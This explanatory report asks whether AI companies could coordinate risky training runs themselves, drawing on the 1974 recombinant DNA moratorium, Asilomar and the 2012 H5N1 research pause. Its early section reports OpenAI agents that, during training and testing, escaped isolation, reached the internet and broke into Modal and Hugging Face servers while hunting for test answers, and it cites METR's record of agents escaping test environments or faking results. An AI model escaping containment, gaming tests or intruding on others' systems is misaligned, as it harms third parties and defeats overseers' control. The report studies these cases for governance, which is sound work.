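# Can Scientists and AI Companies Govern Risky AI Training Runs Themselves?

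## Why AI training runs might need coordination, and who could provide it

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model or a substantially new version of one. Training runs produced the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Capability is hard to measure on a single scale, so some researchers instead use compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out.

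ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said AI development needs to slow down, and that their proposals depended on the companies acting together. One way to do this is through a self-governing body, in which the people or firms doing risky work set and apply their own limits on it. Whether such a body could coordinate training runs depends partly on what a run involves and how many companies would have to agree.

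### Stages, cost and the number of developers

Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This shift matters for safety because a model in reinforcement learning often runs code, uses tools and works through long tasks on the developer's own machines, as well as producing text.

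The run that produces a named product is also the last step of a longer process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to other work, including smaller experiments, generating artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a minority of this spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax (about 23%) and Z.ai (about 12%). These figures are shares of spending rather than of computation, and three companies is a small sample. Still, a rule that counted only final runs would probably miss most of developers' spending on research compute.

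High costs keep the number of frontier developers low. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive single run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, with wide uncertainty. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. A company's total spending is far larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* names five developers as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

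The main practical reason to think self-governance might be possible here is that five companies are few enough to negotiate together. But an agreement among the five would slow the leaders without necessarily slowing the companies behind them. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders might reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost.

### Risks before release, and the Hugging Face incident

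Some of the risks from an AI model start before its release. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test of the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and the agents were looking for the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May, when OpenAI was starting reinforcement learning runs for several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in those runs apart from one another and mostly offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know its significance, and testing resumed. Between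 9 and 13 July, agents got into an application hosted on Modal, another company's cloud service, and then into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own tests until 20 July.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Its investigators found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered it. A rule that covered only the training computation would also have missed the break-in, which happened during testing. A body that wanted to prevent a repeat would need some view of both training and testing.

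The breach also had precedents. The research organisation METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even if few of these were serious, there were too many to treat the breach as a freak event.

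The other risk that arises inside companies is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and each generation speeds up the development of the next. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code is only part of building a model, and people at Anthropic still direct the work. But if AI systems do take over the whole process, it will happen before any customer sees the resulting model.

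### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need to slow progress to gain time, but that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

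Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the standard example in game theory. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, because it takes the lead if the rival slows and avoids falling behind if the rival doesn't. They therefore end up in a race that neither wanted. A signed agreement doesn't remove this incentive, because a developer gains the most from defection, meaning breaking a shared limit, when everyone else complies.

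Some signatories describe a problem that is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the United States and at the various companies see that the others also want to slow down. In this view, each developer would willingly slow down if it were sure the others would too. A coordinating body might then only need to provide good information, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma it would also need to impose penalties. It is hard to tell from public statements which account is right, because a company that planned to defect would also have reason to sound willing.

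The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. One version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and the count later reached 1,324, the figure that the blogger Simon Willison quotes. On the first day the list held 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. On the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival developers for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The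 Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

They wanted the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or for any company to slow down now, and they did not commit themselves or their employers to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

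That last omission drew the sharpest criticism. The Next Web quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that a single company can stop, and OpenAI did delay its frontier reinforcement learning runs after the breach. But its delay did not oblige Google or Anthropic to do the same, and the signatories' complaint was about all the companies at the frontier. Other critics asked why China would wait for American companies, or suspected established firms of using safety to keep out newcomers. Both are serious objections to any self-governing body, whatever the signatories' motives.

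Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left public comments, so the comments are not a poll. They do show how little agreement lay beneath the shared text:

- On urgency, David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- On whether pacing is wise at all, Danny Sawyer of Google warned that it could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, worried that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.
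- On who should act, John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks too consequential to leave to voluntary commitments alone, and wanted binding regulation.
- On rivals, Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American developers feasible and saw an arms race with China as the much larger threat.

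Schulman and Surraco disagree about the most important question here. Neither comment includes evidence that voluntary arrangements succeed or fail, so that evidence has to come from fields that have tried them.

### Three kinds of body

Scientists in a field can agree not to do certain experiments, or to do them only under certain conditions, and rely on one another to comply, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in 1974. This arrangement suits work in which the people who see the danger also decide what happens in the laboratory. It suits AI poorly, because an engineer at a frontier developer can refuse to work on a training run but usually cannot cancel it. The *Pacing the Frontier* comments all carry a notice that their authors speak in a personal capacity. A few signatories, Amodei above all, do have the power to cancel a run, but they hold it as executives who have to consider investors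 and competitors.

An expert panel is a group of specialists appointed to assess evidence or give advice, normally without power to compel anyone. AI already has one. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content. They made no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*) and left decisions to governments and companies.

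A self-regulatory organisation is a body run or funded by an industry that makes rules for its members and disciplines them, sometimes under a government agency. The American securities industry has long had such bodies. One for AI could reach the people who approve budgets and schedule training runs, because its members would be firms. But the firms would also fund it and compete with one another, which would give them reasons to keep its rules weak. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, with support from several other industry leaders, has called for an international standards body that would be closest to this kind of organisation.

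### What a body would have to do

Coordinating training runs involves six separate jobs, and a body may do one of them well without being able to do the others.

- Call a halt. Someone has to decide that a defined kind of work stops for a time (a moratorium), and define it tightly enough that everyone knows whether they are doing it. They also have to say what would allow the work to restart.
- Set limits. These could apply to compute, to the speed of progress or to particular uses of AI in research. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, warned in her comment on the statement against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk. The small share of compute spending that goes to final runs shows how easily a threshold could do so.
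- Agree on the evidence. Clyde and Hadfield signed the same text while disagreeing about whether the danger had arrived. Members who cannot settle that will not settle when to slow down.
- Review projects. Limits are general, and somebody has to judge whether a specific run may go ahead. One tool is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe, which a developer would make before starting.
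- Check compliance. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, analysed what had happened, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had begun in May. An inspector whose subject chooses the dates can establish a good deal about those dates and not much about whether a developer is keeping a promise.
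- Punish breaches. A body might publish a member's failings, fine it, expel it or ask a government to act. The penalty has to cost more than the member expects to gain by defecting, and for a frontier developer a few months' lead could be worth billions of dollars.

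## Halting and then reviewing experiments: recombinant DNA from 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop making certain kinds until someone had looked into the dangers. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, replaced the halt with safety rules. The episode became a model for scientists who want to govern their own work, and in 2017 a group drawing up principles for AI met at the same centre.

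Biologists called the halt by persuasion alone, but the project reviews that followed relied on a government agency's money. Anyone who wants to use the case as a model for AI has to decide whether to copy the halt or the reviews.

### From one postponed experiment to a general worry

In spring 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Berg explained in a 2008 essay that he hoped to use the virus to carry other genes into mammalian cells, because it can insert its DNA into the chromosomes of cells it infects. His group also planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, her instructor there, telephoned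 Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria might escape, colonise people and spread a cause of cancer.

Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and by autumn had postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this research, so he is well informed but not neutral. The virologist David Baltimore, one of the colleagues Berg consulted, recalled that they thought the chance of harm was small but could not call it zero.

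Another dispute that year involved Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who was working with hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections in humans. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted samples for Cold Spring Harbor and listed ways he could force Lewis to supply them. Lewis supplied them and also persuaded NIH to share such viruses only with outside scientists who signed a memorandum about precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of the researchers did not live up to the agreement, so written promises between competitors had already failed once in this field before anyone proposed a moratorium.

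Joining DNA became much easier in 1972, when biologists found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used EcoRI to join two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. When Boyer described the method at a conference in June 1973, the biologists present voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the request.

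The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that by then other biologists were requesting plasmids, and that some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked".

### What the July 1974 letter asked for

Berg and six colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, and their letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

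- Type 1: making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself, because bacteria might then spread the viral genes among people.

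The signatories asked for less caution about a third kind of work, putting animal DNA into bacteria, which they said scientists should weigh carefully but could go ahead with. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen because of their requests.

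The committee chose these limits partly so that scientists would comply. Baltimore said later that the case against the first two types was obvious enough for people to accept without much thought. The argument about animal DNA was more convoluted, and he expected a strict position on it to make the whole statement harder to accept. So the moratorium covered the experiments that the committee thought its colleagues would agree to give up, and it may have left out some dangerous ones.

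When the journal *Nature* reprinted the letter, it dropped a word, and Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, read the altered text as a ban on research he had done for years. He complained in the next issue that the statement could have been "presented less pompously". The condition for restarting was looser than the definitions. Scientists were to wait until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions", which could be read many ways. In practice, the planned meeting gave the halt an end date.

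### How well the halt held

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, also report that everyone complied. Grace's study, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the episode with efforts to make AI safe.

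The evidence that everyone observed the halt is thinner than the number of sources suggests. Berg chaired the committee, Maxine Singer helped organise the Asilomar meeting, and Grace takes the claim from their recollections. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a biologist who did a Type 1 experiment in late 1974 and kept quiet about it might never have been found out. There is some evidence of compliance from the time, though. A month after the letter appeared, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop Type 1 experiments he was already doing, and he sent hundreds of copies of his 16-page memorandum to molecular biologists around the world. The halt also had angry opponents, who would have had good reason to publicise a breach. Widespread cheating therefore seems unlikely, but nobody could have known that compliance was universal.

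Support was already weakening when the halt ended. Watson had signed the letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. It is hard to say whether the agreement would have lasted another year.

### Asilomar

About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975. Around 90 of the invited scientists were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that company and government representatives also attended, along with 16 journalists. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Berg chose the final guest list himself. On the first morning, Baltimore told the participants that if they could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

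Three working groups had prepared reports, and they disagreed about how careful to be. The group on plasmids produced a long, strict classification of experiments, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that its recommendations would become law. The group on animal viruses produced two pages. On the first, it concluded that existing precautions for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. The second was a dissent by Andrew Lewis, who wanted such work to wait until scientists had safer organisms to do it in. The group on DNA from animals and plants sorted experiments into three levels of hazard, with subdivisions. Some scientists were dismayed to find their work in the top level, because few laboratories were secure enough for it.

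Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, did the most to break the deadlock. Until then, participants had mostly discussed physical containment, such as hoods, sealed rooms and restricted entry. Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant weakening the bacteria, plasmids or viruses so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Some participants worked late into the night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning. A day after its first report, the virus group endorsed both kinds of containment.

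Lawyers spoke on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if the research hurt anyone, and that the US Department of Labor might have authority over their laboratories. Berg believed this session changed the outcome, because people who had wanted to carry on with the research no longer thought they could leave without making a recommendation. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the meeting, was disturbed that fear of lawsuits had moved his colleagues more than fear of harming someone.

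The organising committee wrote a statement overnight. It had meant to avoid a vote because it expected to lose, but Brenner asked for one on the last morning. The scientists voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards, and only four or five, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, opposed the statement as a whole. In its summary, published in June as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the committee said that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match the level of containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

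| Estimated risk | When it applied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists could assess the hazards accurately and expected them to be minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | The organism would be new, but the evidence suggested it would not spread differently, cause much more disease or resist treatment | DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, in the safest available host |
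| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded vertebrates, only in a host that grows poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Some experiments that make a human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |
| Too dangerous for now | No existing precaution was good enough | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; large-scale work with harmful products |

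Type 2 experiments with tumour viruses were now allowed, but only in crippled hosts that biologists still had to develop, so for some scientists the delay lasted well beyond February 1975. Watson remembered it lasting about two years.

The weak point in this scheme was its reliance on estimates of risk. The participants had little data, and most did not know much about infectious disease. They also judged their own work leniently. Berg, Watson and Singer all remarked that scientists readily saw dangers in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have found a reason not to worry if his own career had depended on the technique. A shared classification helps with this problem because it leaves less to the judgement of the person who wants to do the experiment.

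### How the statement became binding

On 28 February, the day after the meeting ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time. The committee, which the July 1974 letter had requested, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for all federally supported US laboratories. The speed mattered because it left no long gap between the end of the halt and the start of the rules.

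Writing permanent rules took another sixteen months. In July 1975 the committee overrode a draft by its subcommittee, and 48 biologists petitioned NIH to complain that the new version substantially lowered the safety standards. The committee went back to three different drafts, NIH held public hearings, and the final guidelines came out on 23 June 1976. They graded physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory using good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility, and biological containment from EK1 to EK3, according to how unlikely the host organism was to survive outside the laboratory.

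Under the guidelines, a scientist who wanted NIH money for such an experiment had to assess its hazards, name the levels of physical and biological containment it needed, and plan for spills and other accidents. A biohazards committee at the scientist's institution (later renamed a biosafety committee) then checked the facilities, procedures and staff training, and certified them to NIH. The scientists who reviewed grant applications for NIH also assessed the hazards themselves. The national committee advised on the rules and judged whether newly crippled hosts were safe enough to use.

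The local committee knew the laboratory best, but its institution stood to gain from the grant. The second assessment by NIH's reviewers reduced that conflict of interest. Reviews of AI training runs could be divided the same way, though someone would need to take NIH's role.

The guidelines were legally weak because they were not regulations, and NIH could enforce them only as a condition of its contracts. At first it required each institution to sign a memorandum agreeing to follow them, and an institution that broke them could lose its NIH funding. This was a severe penalty for a university because its biologists had almost no other source of research money. Baltimore told Grace that NIH supplied more than 90% of research money at the time, and that two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, insisted on the same rules.

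### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The Asilomar participants had expected to start strict and loosen the rules as they learned more, and Singer wrote in 1977 that NIH was to review the guidelines at least once a year. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. By then, participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had dismissed one of the main fears, that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. In a report published in March 1978, experts also found the hazard to the general public too small to matter in practice. Experiments continued without accidents, and by 2010 NIH had revised the guidelines nearly 30 times. Economic pressure to develop the technique also grew in the late 1970s, so evidence was probably not the only reason NIH relaxed the rules.

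Since the danger turned out to be almost non-existent, nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against a real one. One discouraging sign comes from George Church, a Harvard geneticist, who told Grace that his group had repeated some of the old tests on crippled *E. coli* and found that the bacteria could survive after all if they fed on the remains of wild ones.

To make a more general point, Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that safety procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the problem, but if a single outbreak would devastate civilisation, they delay the devastation by about a month. Matching containment to estimated risk therefore works well for accidents that people can survive and learn from. It protects much less against a disaster that can happen only once, which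 is the kind that worries many people who want to slow AI.

### Private companies, patents and the new industry

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and many critics expected those companies to ignore them. Berg told Grace that industry followed the guidelines more closely than almost any academic centre did. Baltimore said that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee. Both organisers were again recalling events from forty years earlier, and neither had inspected the companies.

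Their explanation is plausible, though. Companies had plants in the middle of towns, and Berg thought that neighbours would have picketed and shut down any company they caught avoiding the rules. Secure facilities cost less than risking a shutdown, and companies could afford them more easily than universities could. Companies also had no lead to lose by obeying the rules, because most corporate laboratories, according to Berg, had nobody who understood the technique for the first five or ten years. A frontier AI developer has a lead and would give up some of it by following similar rules.

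Commercial interest had begun early. Eli Lilly, the main producer of insulin, sent a representative to Asilomar because bacteria with the right gene might make insulin cheaply. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both the safety concerns and the entrepreneurs' interest to an experiment by John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and obtained it in 1980. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year of the NIH guidelines. Private sources began to provide more of the research money, and many molecular biologists became shareholders, executives or consultants. Berg also went into business, and he discusses his work with the company DNAX in *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry*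 (2000).

Money also changed the politics. In the years after Asilomar, members of Congress considered banning the research altogether. Berg said later that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares "obliterated the concerns", because a ban would now have hurt a valuable American industry. The share sale cannot have started the change, because it took place in October 1980, almost two years after NIH had relaxed its rules, but the promise of an industry may have done so earlier.

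Scheffler (2025) argues that the debates about hazards helped to create commercial biotechnology instead of holding research back. Once the rules were settled, companies in the Boston area thrived under them, according to MIT News' *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). This gives some support to the view that safety rules and profits can coexist, although the rules were mild and were being loosened.

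### Why the halt held, and what is different about AI

Grace concludes that informal social pressure was the main reason for the halt. Scientists raised the alarm without being appointed to, the Academy and the journals spread their request, and colleagues complied even when they disagreed. NIH's money cannot fully explain the halt, since NIH did not enforce it. Still, everyone knew who paid for their research, and NIH's director announced on the day of Berg's press conference that he would act promptly on the committee's requests.

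Social pressure was unusually strong because the field was small and its leaders knew one another. The signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from pressing ahead, so nobody could dismiss the moratorium as a way for the leaders to extend their lead. Biologists also had little reason to do the forbidden experiments in secret. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, with enough detail for others to check, and publishing these experiments would have revealed that they had broken the moratorium. They also had no product to sell, since the new methods had no practical application yet, as the Asilomar summary acknowledged. The halt itself was short, covered only part of the field and ended with a meeting.

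Berg doubted that it could happen again once companies were in charge. In his 2008 essay, which Grace quotes, he advised publicly funded scientists to agree as early as possible with the wider public on how to regulate a new technology, because once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". The astronomer Martin Rees argued similarly in 2003 that a larger field and commercial competition would make a voluntary consensus far harder to reach.

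Companies behaved well after 1976 under rules that publicly funded scientists had already written, so their record does not contradict Berg. His warning is about who writes the rules, and frontier AI is well past the point he had in mind. It has one advantage over molecular biology in 1974, because five developers are easier to gather than the laboratories of a dozen countries. The other conditions are mostly missing. Developers raise their money from investors and customers, so there is no equivalent of NIH to cut off their funding. They can also profit from a model without publishing how they made it, or use it internally without telling anyone that it exists, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face. Even a short halt would cost them revenue, a concern the biologists of 1974 did not have.

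Grace cautions that Asilomar is a single data point. It shows that competitive people can stop experiments for several months because respected colleagues ask them to, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would do the same.

### The critics and the defenders

Hurlbut (2025) writes in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in any particular rule. Critics have attacked that approach since before the meeting ended.

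One complaint was that scientists had shut the public out of a decision that affected everyone. On the third day, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which said that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later pointed out that most participants came from fields that would benefit from the research. Few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. The organisers also edited the statement after the vote and refused to publish the plasmid group's full report because it might look like a minority view.

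Berg replied that the meeting was unusually open for its time. More than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who could question the scientists and join in the discussions. He also thought scientists had won public trust by exposing the risks of their own work when they had every incentive to keep quiet. But that trust was limited. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned recombinant DNA research for three months, later extended the ban to six, and appointed a review board mostly of non-scientists. Fredrickson counts about five years of angry public argument after Asilomar. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting took the criticism seriously enough to invite 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The meeting's statements were to be published only if at least 30 participants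 signed them (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

Critics also said that the scientists' real aim was to keep the government out, and there is good evidence that this was at least one aim. Brenner repeatedly warned those at the meeting that legislation might follow if they did nothing. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", and she testified against federal bills, none of which Congress passed. Defenders do not really deny the motive. They argue that the result was better because NIH could loosen its guidelines as the evidence came in, while a statute would have been much harder to change. This flexibility was useful because the danger turned out to be small. If the evidence had shown a serious danger, the same flexibility would have left the decision to tighten the rules with people who wanted to get on with their research.

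The hardest criticism to answer concerns the agenda. Baltimore announced at the start that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the use of the technique in weapons. Krimsky objected that this left out deliberate misuse and commercial applications. Berg and Singer answered that there was little time, that the other issues were speculative, and that the safety of experiments already under way was more urgent. Berg and Baltimore believed that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. Berg contrasted it with later conferences on stem cells, where people argued about when life begins and reached no agreement.

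They were probably right that a broader agenda would have prevented an agreement in three and a half days. But weapons, which they left off the agenda, turned out to be the more serious danger. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and on the last day one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that weapons scientists there had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer more dangerous pathogens. A voluntary agreement among university biologists could not constrain a secret military programme. The plasmid group had urged governments to ban such work by treaty, and after the meeting Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the existing convention on biological weapons already banned it.

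## Setting limits by summit and statement: influenza research and genome editing

The organisers of Asilomar had a government agency ready to adopt their rules. Scientists who want to limit other research have often had no such partner, so they have relied on published statements. A statement has no legal force, but it can change what scientists do because they need journals to publish their work, universities to employ them and funders to pay them. Once the leaders of a field have called an experiment irresponsible, an editor or a dean has a reason to refuse it. Influenza researchers tried this method in 2012 and geneticists have used it since 2015, although one geneticist ignored the statements in 2018.

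### The influenza pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded groups altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They wanted to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Fouchier described his result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

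Between 2012 and 2026 four decisions stopped some of this research, and the researchers themselves took only one of them.

| Period | Who stopped work | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 influenza researchers | Their own experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Work by anyone who had not signed |
| From January 2013, until new US rules were final | NIH, as funder | The same experiments, wherever US money paid for them | Work with other money, in countries that allowed it |
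| October 2014 to December 2017 | The US government, as funder | New funding and existing contracts for work making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Existing grant-funded work, unless the researchers chose to pause; work with other money |
| From May 2025 | The White House and NIH | Federal funding for projects that officials judged dangerous | Privately funded work |

Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments and sent papers to *Science* and *Nature* before any outside body considered the danger. The journals' editors then asked for an opinion from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. Its voting members are specialists in fields such as microbiology, public health and law enforcement, and representatives of 15 federal agencies and departments attend without a vote. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research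 on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage over the risk of misuse.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its members thought the security risks outweighed the benefits to science and public health, and they wanted the journals to leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. But the board had no power over the journals. It could only advise the health department to ask them for these cuts, and by then the viruses already existed.

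In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended their work as safe and important but agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause because of the "intense public debate", according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They promised to do nothing that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and to stop experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They said in their letter that the pause was to give people time for discussion. The letter is reprinted in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

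In March the advisory board changed its mind and voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, though 6 of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing some details of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June. The pause continued because governments were still reviewing their rules, and it lasted a year instead of 60 days. On 23 January 2013 forty scientists declared it over, writing that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013).

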